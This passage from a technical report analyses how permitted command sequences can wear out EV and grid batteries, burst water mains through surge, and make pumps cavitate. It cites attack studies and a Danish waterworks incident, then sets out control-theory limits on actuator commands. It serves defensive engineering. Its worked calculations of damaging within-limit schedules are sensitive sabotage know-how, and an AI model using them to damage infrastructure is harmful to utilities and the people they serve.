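| Minimum cell voltage | Overdischarging, which dissolves copper inside the cell and can short-circuit it | Deep discharges several times a day |
| Maximum current | Overheating | Constant use at the highest permitted current |
| Temperature range | Thermal runaway, in which the cell's own reactions heat it faster and faster | Years at the warm end of the range |
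| State-of-charge range | Running into the voltage limits | Any number of swings between the two ends |

These limits can stop a crude attack. *EV charger security vulnerability* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that when researchers at the Southwest Research Institute interfered with the signals between a vehicle and its charger, the vehicle's BMS disconnected once the charging power was too high. Narrower limits would also slow ageing, but they would leave the owner less usable energy, so manufacturers compromise.

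### How a cell loses capacity

A cell stores energy by moving lithium into the graphite particles of its anode (the negative electrode) and releases energy as the lithium moves back. It loses capacity when lithium gets trapped on the way or when part of an electrode stops working.

Most of the trapped lithium is usually in the solid-electrolyte interphase, a thin layer on the surface of the graphite anode. The layer forms when lithium at the anode reacts with the electrolyte, the liquid that carries lithium between the electrodes. This uses up lithium and raises the cell's resistance. The layer grows faster when the cell is warmer or more fully charged, according to *Extra Throughput versus Days Lost in load-shifting V2G services* (2024). Growth slows as the layer thickens, because the electrolyte has to diffuse through it to reach the graphite.

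Lithium plating is the build-up of metallic lithium on a graphite anode when lithium arrives faster than the graphite can absorb it. Models usually assume that it begins when the anode's potential falls below 0 volts relative to lithium metal, as *A Continuum of Physics-Based Lithium-Ion Battery Models Reviewed* (2022) explains. Fast charging, cold and a nearly full anode lower that potential. Some of the metal dissolves again, but the rest becomes unusable and can eventually cause a short circuit. An ordinary battery management system cannot check whether the anode is below 0 volts, because the only voltage it measures is the one between the two electrodes.

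The electrode particles can also crack because they swell and shrink as lithium enters and leaves. High currents add strain because the outside of a particle fills or empties before the inside. If a piece breaks away, the lithium in it may be lost. Modellers can treat this cracking with the same kind of fatigue equations that engineers use for metal.

Each kind of damage can speed up the others. The surface layer grows faster on the fresh surface inside a crack than on graphite it already covers, according to *Lithium-ion battery degradation* (2021). A 2023 paper with the same main title describes how the growing layer can use up enough liquid to dry out part of the electrode. The rest of the electrode then carries more current, which speeds up both plating and cracking. A cycle late in a battery's life may therefore do more damage than an identical one early on.

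### Ageing with time and ageing with use

Calendar ageing happens even when a battery is at rest, while cycle ageing comes from charging and discharging. *Electric Vehicle Battery Degradation Under Electric Grid Operations* reports a test of calendar ageing in which cells sat unused for 66 weeks. Those kept at 55 °C and 81.5% charge lost 13% of their capacity, while those at −27 °C and 99% charge lost 1%. The colder cells were fuller, so temperature mattered more than charge level over this range.

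Semi-empirical models fit simple equations to such tests. Schmalstieg, Käbitz and colleagues (2014), in *A holistic aging model for Li(NiMnCo)O2 based 18650 lithium-ion batteries*, give one for a common type of cylindrical cell:

*C* = 1 − *α* · *t*^0.75 − *β* · √*Q*

*C* is the remaining share of the original capacity, *t* the cell's age in days, and *Q* the total charge that has passed through it, in ampere-hours. The first loss term describes calendar ageing and the second cycle ageing. Their coefficients are

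*α* = (7.543*V* − 23.75) × 10⁶ × e^(−6976/*T*)

*β* = 0.007348 (*V̄* − 3.667)² + 0.00076 + 0.004081*D*

*V* is the cell's voltage at rest, which rises with its state of charge, and *T* is its temperature in kelvins. *V̄* is the average voltage during cycling. *D* is the depth of discharge, the size of each swing as a share of the full capacity.

| Change, with everything else the same | Effect in the model |
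|---|---|
| Temperature from 25 to 35 °C | Calendar loss 2.1 times as large |
| Resting voltage from 3.7 to 4.1 volts | Calendar loss 1.7 times as large |
| Swings of 80% instead of 10%, around 3.667 volts | Cycle loss 3.4 times as large for the same total charge |

A BMS would normally permit every value in the table. The coefficients apply only to the cells the researchers tested, and the equation has no term for current. *A User-centric Game for Balancing V2G Benefits with Battery Degradation* (2025) uses a model that includes current, measured relative to the battery's capacity.

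Evidence from vehicles is mixed on whether higher charging current ages batteries faster. *High-Power Fast Charging Is The Leading Cause Of EV Battery Degradation* (Kothari) reports a study in which the batteries of vehicles that regularly used chargers of 100 kW or more aged faster than those of vehicles that mostly charged slowly. Some packs could lose nearly a quarter of their capacity in eight years. Other studies have found little effect, and drivers who often use fast chargers may also drive further or live somewhere hotter, which could explain some of the difference.

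### Sixteen years or four

Manufacturers often rate a battery in equivalent full cycles, which EVKX's *EV battery degradation* defines as the energy that has passed through the battery relative to its full capacity. Two discharges of 50% therefore count as one cycle.

An idealised grid battery rated for 6,000 equivalent full cycles lasts about 16 years at one cycle a day and about 4 years at four. Its voltage, current, temperature and state of charge can stay within their limits in both cases. The power limit guarantees a minimum life by this count. If a full charge and a full discharge each take at least two hours, the battery can complete at most six cycles a day, so 6,000 cycles take at least 1,000 days.

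Calendar ageing narrows the gap in battery life between light and heavy use. Suppose that 6,000 cycles remove 20% of a battery's original capacity, that calendar ageing removes another 1 percentage point a year, and that the owner replaces the battery after it has lost 20%. It then lasts about 9 years at one cycle a day and 3.4 years at four. Quadrupling the use divides its life by 2.6, compared with 4 if there were no calendar ageing. The count of equivalent cycles is also cruder than Miner's sum, because it gives ten swings of 10% the same weight as one swing of 100%.

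### What manipulated charging might cost

In *Vulnerabilities of Electric Vehicle Battery Packs to Cyberattacks*, Sripad, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2017) simulated an intruder who overrides the battery management system and overcharges a new pack for an hour after each charge. With each cell 0.4 volts above its normal maximum, the pack fell to 80% of its original capacity in about 200 days. This attack exceeds the permitted operating range, and a voltage limit that the intruder could not change would have prevented it.

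The same paper simulated an attack that needs no such override, in which the air conditioning and other accessories draw power for an hour once the pack is full. It reports the extra growth in resistance only relative to the smallest result in the set, so it does not show how much capacity the pack would lose. A new pack was more vulnerable than an old one because its surface layer was still thin and could grow quickly.

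Fakouri Fard and Liu (2025), in *Targeted Algorithmic Purpose-Driven Cyber Attacks in Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization*, simulated 500 vehicles whose chargers coordinate overnight to even out demand on the local grid. The attack made 50 of the vehicles switch their charging rate at every step. Each rate stayed between zero and the charger's maximum, and each vehicle still had to receive the energy its owner requested. They treat the switching as harmful to the batteries but don't calculate the lost capacity. The harm may be modest, because the total energy is fixed and the switching adds no full cycles. Any extra wear would have to come from the higher current in the steps when a vehicle is charging.

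*From Balance to Breach* (2025) simulates an attack that manipulates the signals to cloud-controlled grid batteries to unbalance the grid. It does not examine battery life.

Better evidence comes from research on legitimate V2G, which makes a battery do extra work within its limits. Devie, Baure and Dubarry (2017), in *Durability and Reliability of EV Batteries under Electric Utility Grid Operations*, cycled commercial cells in a laboratory. Discharging to the grid for an hour once a day increased the capacity loss by 33%, and doing so twice a day increased it by 75%. Both figures are relative increases in the loss, which was between 5 and 9% of capacity after the equivalent of 18 months' driving. The researchers projected that cells discharged twice a day might last less than four years.

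EPRI's *Battery Performance Assessment of Vehicle-to-Grid Capable Electric Vehicles* (2023) describes a test of whole packs at a constant 30 °C. Packs lost about 1.5% of their capacity a year from driving alone, and sending 43% of the battery's energy to the grid every day took away another 1.8%. Over ten years, the losses would be 15% from driving alone and 33% from both uses together. Those totals are linear extrapolations from the equivalent of 4.3 years of testing, and the packs were small, with cells from around 2014. A larger pack would cycle less deeply for the same energy.

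The Mobility House Energy's *Optimizing Battery Lifespan* (2025), a simulation with RWTH Aachen University, gives a much lower estimate, with V2G adding 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points of ageing over ten years. The company sells V2G services, but its assumptions also explain much of the difference, since most of the simulated swings in charge were smaller than 30% and stayed between 20% and 80%. In the same simulation, delaying charging so that the battery spent less time full reduced ageing by 3.3 to 6.8 percentage points compared with charging to full immediately. An intruder could undo that reduction by charging the battery early.

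Extra cycling can lengthen a battery's life if it keeps the battery from sitting at full charge. *The potential and viability of V2G for California BEV drivers* (2026) finds that the net effect depends on how sensitive the cells are to calendar ageing. None of these V2G studies tested a schedule designed to do harm, so they show how much ageing ordinary heavy use causes, but not how much the worst permitted schedule would cause.

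### Warranties, ageing costs and health estimates

Battery storage warranties commonly guarantee a stated share of capacity for a set number of years or until a set amount of energy has passed through the battery, whichever comes first. The energy limit is set by a throughput clause. For example, a 1 MWh battery might be covered for ten years or 3,650 MWh of discharge. One full cycle a day would reach both limits at the same time, while four a day would end the warranty after two and a half years.

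The clause protects the manufacturer from heavy use, but it protects the battery only if someone monitors the total or programs the controller to ration it. The count usually comes from the battery's own electronics, which an intruder may be able to alter. A separate meter at the grid connection would provide a check, but Brattle's *Securing Battery Energy Storage Systems from Cyberthreats* (2025) reports that contracts sometimes prevent owners from inspecting or monitoring components. For vehicles, EPRI gives a typical warranty requirement of ten years and 150,000 miles. Mileage is a poor measure of V2G wear because the odometer does not move when a parked car discharges to the grid.

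An operator can also include the cost of ageing in dispatch decisions. If new cells for the 1 MWh store cost $150,000 and last 6,000 cycles, each megawatt-hour discharged causes $25 of battery wear. The software then cycles the store only when the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds $25 plus the cost of energy losses. More detailed models, such as the one in *A User-centric Game*, vary the ageing cost with temperature and current.

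Counting ageing as a cost discourages wasteful cycling but doesn't forbid it. If a false forecast shows a price gap of $100, the software will cycle the battery as often as it can and record a profit each time. A false temperature reading can also make wear look cheaper than it is. *Degradation-based Energy Management for Microgrids in the Presence of Energy Storage Elements* (2025), which uses ageing costs to dispatch storage in small local grids, warns that false data can mislead economic dispatch.

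State-of-health estimation measures how much a battery has worn, usually as its present capacity divided by its original capacity. *Relax, Estimate, and Track* (Jiang, Shi and Moura, 2024) proposes pausing the current for a few minutes during charging and estimating the state of charge and state of health from the measurements. During the pause, a cell's voltage settles towards a value that indicates its state of charge. Suppose the resting voltages show that a cell has gone from 30 to 80% charge while 45 ampere-hours flowed in. Its full capacity is then 45 ÷ 0.5, or 90 ampere-hours, and if it held 100 when new, its health is 90%.

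If the current sensor reads 10% too high, the same calculation gives 99 ampere-hours, and the worn cell appears almost new. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) showed that shifting one voltage reading by a tenth of a volt also made the estimated state of charge differ from the true value. In a hypothetical scenario, Sandia National Laboratories (2026) lists overcharging, degradation and fire among the possible results of corrupted voltage readings, because the BMS applies its safety limits to the same measurements.

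Accurate readings can also give too little warning. Devie and colleagues found that measured capacity did not reliably predict future capacity loss in their cycled cells, because "silent" damage was building up that would later accelerate it. A full test discharge through a separate meter would expose falsified readings, but it takes the battery out of service and could still miss damage that has not yet reduced the capacity.

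## Water hammer, cavitation and the sequencing of valves and pumps

A water main can burst within seconds of an ordinary command to shut a valve or stop a pump. The water in a long pipe is heavy, and its momentum raises the pressure when something blocks the flow. Engineers call this pressure rise water hammer, or surge. Its size depends on how quickly the flow changes and how long the pipe is, but a controller's fixed limits usually apply to valve position or pump speed.

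### How a pressure wave forms

When a valve at the end of a pipe shuts suddenly, the water touching it stops first. The water behind runs into it, compresses slightly and stops too. The boundary between stopped and moving water travels back up the pipe as a pressure wave. Its speed, *a*, is lower than the speed of sound in open water because the pipe wall stretches a little.

In one second the wave stops a length *a* of water. If the pipe has cross-section *A* and water has density *ρ*, that length has a mass of *ρaA*, and slowing it by Δ*v* removes momentum of *ρaA*Δ*v*. The force that removes it is the extra pressure times the area, Δ*p* · *A*. Dividing both by *A* gives Joukowsky's relation:

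Δ*p* = *ρ* · *a* · Δ*v*

Suppose an idealised water main normally runs at 5 bar and is rated for 10. If water flowing at 1 m/s, an ordinary speed in a pipe, stops completely, the surge is the density (1,000 kg per cubic metre) times the wave speed (1,200 m/s) times the change in flow speed (1 m/s). That is 1,200,000 pascals, or 12 bar, which brings the total to 17 bar, far above the rating.

The pressure stays high until a relieving wave arrives. The reservoir that feeds the pipe holds its own pressure steady, so the wave reflects there as a wave of lower pressure and returns to the valve. Lecture notes from FIU, a university in Florida, treat the time for this round trip as the time to the reservoir and back, which is 2*L* ÷ *a* for a pipe of length *L*. In a 3 km main it is 6,000 ÷ 1,200, or 5 seconds. A valve that shuts in 4 seconds therefore causes the same 12 bar as one that shuts instantly.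 If the flow takes longer to stop and falls evenly, the surge shrinks in proportion:

| Time the flow takes to stop | Surge | Total pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds or less | 12 bar | 17 bar |
| 10 seconds | 6 bar | 11 bar |
| 20 seconds | 3 bar | 8 bar |
| 60 seconds | 1 bar | 6 bar |

Valve Magazine (2026) gives the same formula for the shortest safe closing time, but measures the pipe length only as far as the next elbow, tee or other structure. An elbow reflects very little of the pressure wave, so in a long main with bends this method could give a closing time that is much too short.

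### Why a limit on valve speed does not limit the surge

According to the table, a 20-second closure is slow enough for this main, so the engineer might limit the valve to 5% of its travel per second. But the table assumes that the flow falls at a steady rate, which doesn't happen when the valve itself closes at a steady rate.

In a long pipe, friction along the wall resists the flow far more than an open valve does. If the open valve contributes 1% of the total resistance, increasing its resistance tenfold cuts the flow by only about 4%. KYPipe, which supplies surge-modelling software, says in *Using Control Valves for Surge Protection* that a closing valve begins to affect the flow significantly when it is 70 to 90% closed. In an example from Siemens, 70% of the reduction in flow came in the last 20% of a ball valve's travel.

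With that valve on the idealised main, the last 20% of travel takes 4 seconds, which is less than the wave's return time, so the surge is roughly 70% of the full 12 bar. The main reaches about 13 bar even though the valve never exceeds its rate limit. A full closure would have to take about 70 seconds to bring the surge back to 3 bar. Pumps & Systems, a trade magazine, warns that a longer closing time does not necessarily reduce the surge in proportion.

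Designers can shorten the closure by moving the valve quickly at first and slowly near the end. KYPipe suggests the simpler remedy of running the valve at 25% open. In many systems this hardly affects normal flow, and it greatly reduces the surge when the valve closes. The benefit depends on keeping the closing time fixed, so that the valve travels a shorter distance in the same time. Under a fixed rate limit, the last quarter of the travel would take no longer than before, and the surge would be much the same.

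Surges from several valves can add up. Suppose two valves draw water from the idealised main, and shutting either one quickly slows the flow there by 0.4 m/s. One surge alone raises the pressure by 4.8 bar to 9.8 bar, just within the main's rating. If the two surges overlap, the pressure reaches 14.6 bar. Separate rate limits on the two valves cannot prevent this, though a limit on the combined change in flow could. Reflected waves also take time to die away, so a valve that moves again too soon can add to its own earlier surge.

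Valve Magazine (2017) notes that emergency shutdown valves must cut off flow quickly, so the pipe around them needs protection other than slow closing.

### Stopping a pump in the wrong order

*TM 5-813-9*, a US military manual, identifies pump shutdown, rather than valve operation, as the most common cause of surge in a typical pumping station whose pumps stop and restart several times a day. When the pumps stop, the water beyond them keeps moving under its own momentum and leaves low pressure behind it. The weight of the water uphill then stops the column and drives it back towards the station. If a check valve, which lets water through in one direction only, shuts after the flow has reversed, it causes another surge.

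Operators can avoid most of the water hammer from a pump shutdown by slowly closing the valve at the pump's outlet, then stopping the pump once hardly any water is moving. Stopping the pump first uses the same two permitted commands, but the pump stops at full flow. An interlock can enforce the safe order by blocking the stop command until the valve has closed, but a power cut will still stop the pump.

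*Simulation of Valve Closure after Pump Failure in Pipeline* models a valve that closes quickly to a small leak at the moment the flow reverses after a pump fails, then shuts completely over a longer time. In the simulation, this suppressed the surge entirely but let a little water flow backwards. A valve with a fixed closing schedule might not achieve the same result, because the method depends on the valve responding to the reversal.

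### When the water column breaks

Joukowsky's relation applies to falls in pressure as well as rises. If a pump stops suddenly and the flow leaving it slows by 1 m/s, the relation predicts a fall of 12 bar. But the main runs at only 5 bar above atmospheric pressure, so a fall of about 6 bar brings the pressure close to a vacuum, at which water boils even at room temperature.

*Water hammer with column separation* (Bergant, Simpson and Tijsseling, 2004) describes how a pocket of vapour opens, typically at a high point, a change of slope or a closed end, and grows as the water on either side moves apart. The low pressure in the pocket slows the water and eventually pulls it back. The pocket then collapses, and the two columns of water collide with each other or one strikes the closed end. Bergant and colleagues point out that pockets can form and collapse many times in a single event.

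The collision can raise the pressure above the value that Joukowsky's relation gives for the original change in flow. Simpson and Wylie explain in *Numerical Modeling of Column Separation with Large Pressure Pulses* that a collapsing pocket can add a short pulse to the waves already in the pipe. Walters and Leishear also warn that the relation may underestimate the pressure under several conditions. A pipe built to withstand 17 bar would therefore pass the design check for a sudden valve closure but might still burst after a pump stopped.

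The low pressure can do damage before any collision. Machine Design warns that a pipe may buckle or collapse when the pressure outside exceeds the pressure inside, and that large, low-pressure pipes are the most vulnerable.

### Cavitation, and a pump damaged through a valve

Cavitation is the formation and collapse of vapour bubbles in a liquid as its pressure changes. In a pump, bubbles form at the inlet if the pressure there is too low, then collapse as they reach higher pressure inside the impeller, the rotating part that drives the water. The shocks pit the metal, and the vibration can damage seals and bearings. Practical Engineering's *What is Fluid Cavitation?* compares the noise to gravel moving through a pipe. Cavitation usually erodes a pump gradually, unlike column separation, which can break a pipe in one event.

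A designer can check for cavitation by adding up pressures, expressed as metres of water. Suppose an idealised pump draws from an open tank whose surface is 2 metres above the pump's inlet. Atmospheric pressure adds another 10.3 metres. The pressure at the inlet must exceed the water's boiling pressure, which is about 0.2 metres at 20 °C, by at least 4 metres. The inlet pipe and its valve can therefore reduce the pressure by about 8 metres. At 80 °C, the boiling pressure is much higher, which leaves less than 4 metres for the pipe and valve. A valve position that is safe with cold water can thus make the pump cavitate with hot water, so a single fixed limit on the valve would either permit damage or restrict the cold flow needlessly.

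In *Evil Bubbles*, a talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Marina Krotofil (2017) made an industrial pump cavitate on stage by changing the position of an upstream valve, without sending commands to the pump itself. The valve and pump had no electronic connection, so the effect reached the pump through the water. According to Fox Business' *Evil, Metal-Destroying Bubbles Are Hackers' New Best Friends*, she used the valve because plants often protect pumps more strictly than valves, and sometimes keep pumps off the network entirely.

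The demonstration also included false readings to hide the valve's position. Krotofil then exposed these readings by comparing them with the state of the pump. The pressure the pump was adding corresponded to a flow of about 21 to 22 US gallons a minute, but the flow reading was 53.

The talk lasted 50 minutes, too short for cavitation to wear out an impeller, so it showed the cause of the damage more clearly than the damage itself. Krotofil also stressed that such an attack would be hard in a real plant, because an intruder would struggle to tell how severe the cavitation was or how long the pump would last, and would have to hide the problem until the pump failed. She thought widespread attacks of this kind were unlikely in the near future, and gave water hammer as an example of one that would need precise engineering and close coordination.

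### Burst pipes at a Danish waterworks

In December 2024, intruders using apparently much cruder methods burst at least one pipe in Denmark. According to *The cyber threat against the Danish water sector* (2025), an assessment by Denmark's Centre for Cyber Security (CFCS), pro-Russian activists manipulated the water pressure through the operating systems of a small waterworks. Low pressure briefly left 450 households without water. High pressure later burst a pipe, cutting off water to about 50 households for several hours. The centre blames weak security and does not think the attackers had singled out the water sector.

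A year later, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (2025) attributed the attack to a group called Z-Pentest, which it linked to the Russian state. The statement gives no physical details, but Euronews (2025) reports that, according to the service, at least three pipes burst at the Tureby-Alkestrup waterworks, south of Copenhagen.

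Jan Hansen, the chairman of the waterworks, described the incident to Andersen (2026) for *Hybridkrigen ramte Danmark*. An alarm went off at night because the pumps were at zero. Hansen assumed there had been a power cut and restarted the system, but then found the pumps turned fully up. He suspected a mistake by the waterworks' IT manager, who told him, "You have guests." Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, dates the burst to the day after the first outage and gives the control system's password as 1234.

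None of these accounts gives the pressure in the pipes, their rating or their condition, or establishes whether a sudden surge broke the pipes or the pumps held the pressure too high. The sequence of low and then high pressure fits water hammer and steady overpressure equally well. Filling a main quickly after it has lost pressure can cause a surge, especially if air has got in. A fixed maximum on pressure would have prevented steady overpressure if the intruders could not change it. Without the plant's limits, nobody can say whether this was a within-envelope attack.

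Danish waterworks report many other incidents, but few details. B.T.'s *Hvert ottende vandværk har været udsat for cyberangreb* (2026) reports that 83 of 691 consumer-owned waterworks surveyed said they had ever experienced a cyberattack. The head of the organisation that ran the survey cautioned that some of the attacks may not have been serious. One of the waterworks, Udsholt Vandværk, disconnected from the internet during an attack in 2025 and ran offline without its customers noticing.

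### Protection built into the pipework

Engineers had to control surge long before anyone connected a pump to a network, because power cuts and operating mistakes also cause it. Many of their devices respond directly to the water or to the machine's motion. An open tank beside a pipe, for example, works without measurements, unlike the exhaust valves at Natanz, which relied on measurements that malware could falsify.

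Such a surge tank gives moving water somewhere to go. Suppose one stands next to the valve on the 3 km main and has 25 times the pipe's cross-section. When the valve shuts, the water flows up into the tank until gravity stops it. If *R* is the ratio of the cross-sections and *g* is gravity, and friction is negligible, the level rises by

*z* = *v* · √(*L* ÷ *gR*)

For a flow of 1 m/s, the water in the surge tank rises about 3.5 metres, which adds 0.35 bar instead of 12. The pipe between the tank and the valve can still get the full surge, so the tank has to be close to the valve. It also has to be tall enough to hold the column of water that the main's normal pressure supports, which is about 50 metres at 5 bar. On flat ground, engineers often use a closed vessel with compressed air above the water instead.

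| Device | How it reduces the surge | What it may not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Air vessel | Its compressed air cushions changes in flow | A larger change than expected, or lost air |
| Relief valve | It opens above a set pressure and releases water | A rise faster than it can open, or low pressure |
| Air valve | It admits air when the pressure falls too low | Water columns that collide if the air escapes too fast |
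| Flywheel | Its momentum keeps a pump turning after the power fails | A valve that shuts while the pump is running |
| Slow-closing actuator | Its gearing or restricted oil flow limits the valve's speed | A pump that stops, or several valves that close together |

A mechanical limit on an actuator is still a rate limit, so it has the weakness described earlier if the designer considers only the total closing time. However, an intruder cannot remove it by changing software. Relief valves have the same advantage only if their pressure threshold is set mechanically and no remotely operated valve can cut them off from the pipe.

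All these devices work whatever the command, but only within the range of events engineers sized them for. A designer might allow for every pump losing power at full flow, but not for the pumps restarting while the water is still surging back and forth. In the idealised surge tank, the level takes about nine minutes to complete a swing. If the flow stops, resumes and stops again during that time, the second rise can add to the first, and a tank sized for one stop may overflow. A new pump or a longer main can also invalidate the original sizing, even without an attack.

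Surge protection on the main does not prevent cavitation in a pump when too little water reaches its inlet. A separate pressure switch at the inlet can stop the pump before cavitation does much harm, even if the controller keeps commanding it to run. But the switch stops the pump suddenly, so engineers also have to size the main's surge protection for that stop.

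## What static bounds and rate limits can and cannot guarantee

Fixed limits on commands allow many sequences that damage equipment, but in a stable plant, a static bound does limit how far any permitted sequence can drive temperatures, pressures and speeds. Engineers can calculate that range without knowing how the controller works, which is useful when the controller is a neural network that nobody can fully check. Rate limits narrow the range further, but neither kind of limit controls how much wear builds up.

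### How far bounded commands can push a stable system

Suppose an idealised room keeps 90% of any deviation from its normal temperature from one minute to the next, and heating or cooling adds up to 1 °C either way. If *x* is the deviation and *u* the effect of the command, then

*x*(*k* + 1) = 0.9*x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*)

Full heating from a normal start gives deviations of 1, 1.9, 2.71 °C and so on, approaching 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 °C. No other permitted sequence goes higher, because any weaker command adds less heat. The reachable set, meaning all the states that permitted commands can drive a system into, is therefore the range from −10 to 10 °C.

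This result depends on the room losing some of its deviation each minute. With perfect insulation, the factor would be 1 instead of 0.9, and the temperature would keep rising without limit as heating continued. A tank's level rises this way when inflow slightly exceeds outflow. With a factor above 1, the system is unstable, so even a small deviation grows by itself. In both cases, a static bound on the command does not limit the state.

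### Tightening the bounds until danger is out of reach

A real plant has many interacting quantities, and the exact shape of its reachable set is usually too complicated to calculate. In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017), Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues enclose the set in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in any number of dimensions. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous state, neither does the reachable set.

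They describe the plant by *x*(*k* + 1) = *Fx*(*k*) + *Gu*(*k*), where *x* and *u* are now lists of numbers and *F* and *G* are matrices. The ellipsoid consists of all states for which *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* is at most *m*, the number of actuators. The matrix *P* sets its shape, and the method looks for a *P* that satisfies this condition for every state and command:

*V*(*k* + 1) ≤ *aV*(*k*) + (1 − *a*) Σ *uᵢ*² ÷ *γᵢ*

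Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1, and *γᵢ* is the square of the bound on actuator *i*. Each term in the sum is at most 1 for a permitted command, so the sum is at most *m*. If *V* is at most *m* now, it will be at most *am* + (1 − *a*)*m* = *m* after the next step. A plant that starts at rest, where *V* is zero, can therefore never leave the ellipsoid. The researchers try many values of *a* and use a standard optimisation to find the smallest ellipsoid for each. For the one-variable room, the method gives exactly −10 to 10 °C.

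The second stage tightens the actuator bounds. An engineer first marks off the dangerous states with flat boundaries, such as a vessel's pressure rating. Another optimisation then searches for the loosest bounds whose ellipsoid touches these boundaries without crossing them. If a deviation of 6 °C were dangerous in the room, the bound on heating and cooling would fall from 1 to 0.6 °C a minute.

How much the actuator bounds must be tightened depends heavily on where the dangerous regions lie. In an example with two actuators, Kafash and colleagues kept the system away from one dangerous region by cutting the first actuator's bound by 3% and the second's by 28%. When they added a second region, the cuts grew to 53% and 72%. They also simulated 10,000 random runs under one set of tightened bounds, and the runs filled most of the ellipsoid, so in this case the method wasted little of the safe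 range.

A larger example has three vehicles driving at 60 km/h with gaps of 1 metre. Each vehicle uses radar to keep its distance, and a second controller adds commands based on data exchanged by radio. When the second controller's commands had their original bounds of about 1 m/s², false data made two vehicles collide in the simulation. The method reduced the bounds to between 0.17 and 0.22 m/s², and the same attack no longer caused a crash. The tighter bounds also made the vehicles take longer to reach their intended speed.

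The guarantee holds whether the intruder alters the commands or deceives the controller with false sensor readings, because both attacks must act through the bounded commands. But the example protects only against attacks through the second controller, because the vehicle model includes the radar controller and assumes that it keeps working correctly. Without the radar controller, even a small constant difference in speed would eventually close a gap, just as steady heating would warm the insulated room without limit.

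The method also requires a plant that starts from its normal state and an accurate linear model, in which doubling a command doubles its effect. Valves, pumps and batteries often behave linearly only near one operating point. Engineers can leave a margin for model errors, but that restricts normal operation further.

### When an intruder controls only part of the command

An intruder may control some of a plant's actuators while the operator's controller uses the rest to counter the attack. In *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019) asked how large the intruder's share must be before no defence can succeed. They gave the intruder a share *α* of the permitted command range and the defender the remaining 1 − *α*, so the combined commands never exceed the original bound.

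The answer depends on *ρ*, the factor by which the plant's most persistent motion shrinks or grows at each step (0.9 for the room). It also depends on *H*, the size of the safe range divided by the largest change that a full command can cause in one step. In a stable plant, the attack cannot be defended against if

*α* > [1 + *H*(1 − *ρ*)] ÷ 2

Suppose the room must stay within 5 °C of normal, so *H* is 5. The threshold is then (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 75%. An intruder with that share can heat the room by 0.75 °C a minute while the defender cools it by 0.25 °C. The net heating of 0.5 °C a minute eventually brings the room to 5 °C above normal, and any larger share pushes it past the limit. If the room may deviate by 10 °C, the threshold is 100%. This agrees with the reachable set, since even an intruder with the full range cannot move the room more than 10 °C from normal.

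For an unstable plant, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *ρ*), which is always below one half. The defender needs the larger share of control because the plant's own motion adds to the attack's effect. For the same reason, a static bound protects an unstable plant only while someone other than the attacker retains enough control to stabilise it.

The formula gives a threshold above which defence is impossible, but it doesn't prove that defence is possible below it. Trodden and colleagues found in their numerical examples that smaller shares could be enough for the intruder. Their result assumes that the most persistent motion grows or fades without oscillating, so it does not directly cover resonance.

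### A rate limit against a lightly damped mode

An idealised machine has a single mode at 0.25 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.02. Its command may move up to 5% either side of the normal value and change by up to 2% a second. The displacement is scaled so that a steady command of 1% moves the machine by 1%.

A defender can first find the largest smooth oscillation that these limits allow. The command *A* sin *ω*₀*t* changes fastest as it crosses zero, at a rate of *Aω*₀. With *ω*₀ = 2π × 0.25, or 1.57 radians per second, the rate limit allows an amplitude of up to 2 ÷ 1.57, or about 1.3%. At resonance the machine amplifies this by 1 ÷ (2*ζ*) = 25, so it swings by about ±32%.

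The command uses only a quarter of its permitted range, so the engineer could tighten the static bound from 5% to 2% without affecting this oscillation. The limits are reasonable for ordinary use, since a single move of 5% at the full rate of 2% a second leaves the machine swinging by only about 2.4%.

Combining the two steps gives the response to the largest permitted sinusoid under a rate limit *r*:

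*X* = *r* ÷ 2*ζω*₀

To hold the response to 5%, the rate limit has to fall to 2 × 0.02 × 1.57 × 5, or about 0.3% a second. A legitimate move of 5% then takes 16 seconds instead of 2.5. That delay is probably acceptable for a large boiler, but it might not be for a generator that has to make up a sudden shortage of power.

The formula also shows that rate limits protect against fast modes better than slow ones. If the same machine had its mode at 2.5 Hz, the original limit of 2% a second would hold the response to about 3%. An engineer therefore cannot judge a rate limit without knowing the frequency and damping of the equipment's modes. Damping is often harder to determine than frequency. If the true damping ratio in the example were 0.01, the machine would swing by 64%.

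### The worst command the limits accept

A sinusoid is convenient to calculate with, but other permitted commands can produce a larger response. To find the maximum, engineers use the impulse response *h*(*t*), which describes how the machine moves after one very brief push. The displacement at any moment is the sum of the machine's responses to all earlier commands:

*x*(*t*) = ∫ *h*(*τ*) *u*(*t* − *τ*) d*τ*

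If the command always stays between −*M* and *M*, the sum is largest when every past command was at its bound, with the sign that made its contribution positive. The displacement therefore cannot exceed *M* ∫ |*h*(*τ*)| d*τ*. The integral of the absolute impulse response is called the peak gain.

For a lightly damped mode, the peak gain is close to 2 ÷ (π*ζ*). At a damping ratio of 0.02 it is about 32, compared with 25 for a sinusoid. (The earlier response of 32% is unrelated.) With a static bound of 5% and no rate limit, the worst displacement is therefore about 159%. To reduce that to 5% with the static bound alone, the engineer would have to restrict the command to 0.16% either side of normal, which would make it almost useless for control.

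The rate limit helps because it prevents the worst command in that calculation, which jumps instantly from one bound to the other. Applying the same reasoning to the command's rate of change gives the largest possible gap between the machine's position and the position where the present command would hold it. For this machine, the gap is at most 20.3 seconds times the rate limit. At 2% a second it can reach about 41%, so the rate limit removes roughly three-quarters of the worst-case movement but still leaves far too much.

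| Rate limit, % per second | Response to the largest sinusoid | Largest gap from any permitted command | Time for a 5% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 41% | 2.5 seconds |
| 0.314 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 16 seconds |
| 0.247 | 3.9% | 5.0% | 20 seconds |

An engineer who tested only sinusoids would choose the middle row and believe that the machine could never swing by more than 5%. The last row gives a limit that holds for every command sequence, provided the model is right. This limit guarantees protection against resonance without any information about the controller, but it slows every legitimate move to protect against movements near one frequency. A frequency-dependent limit could restrict only those movements.

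### Cycles, drift and combinations

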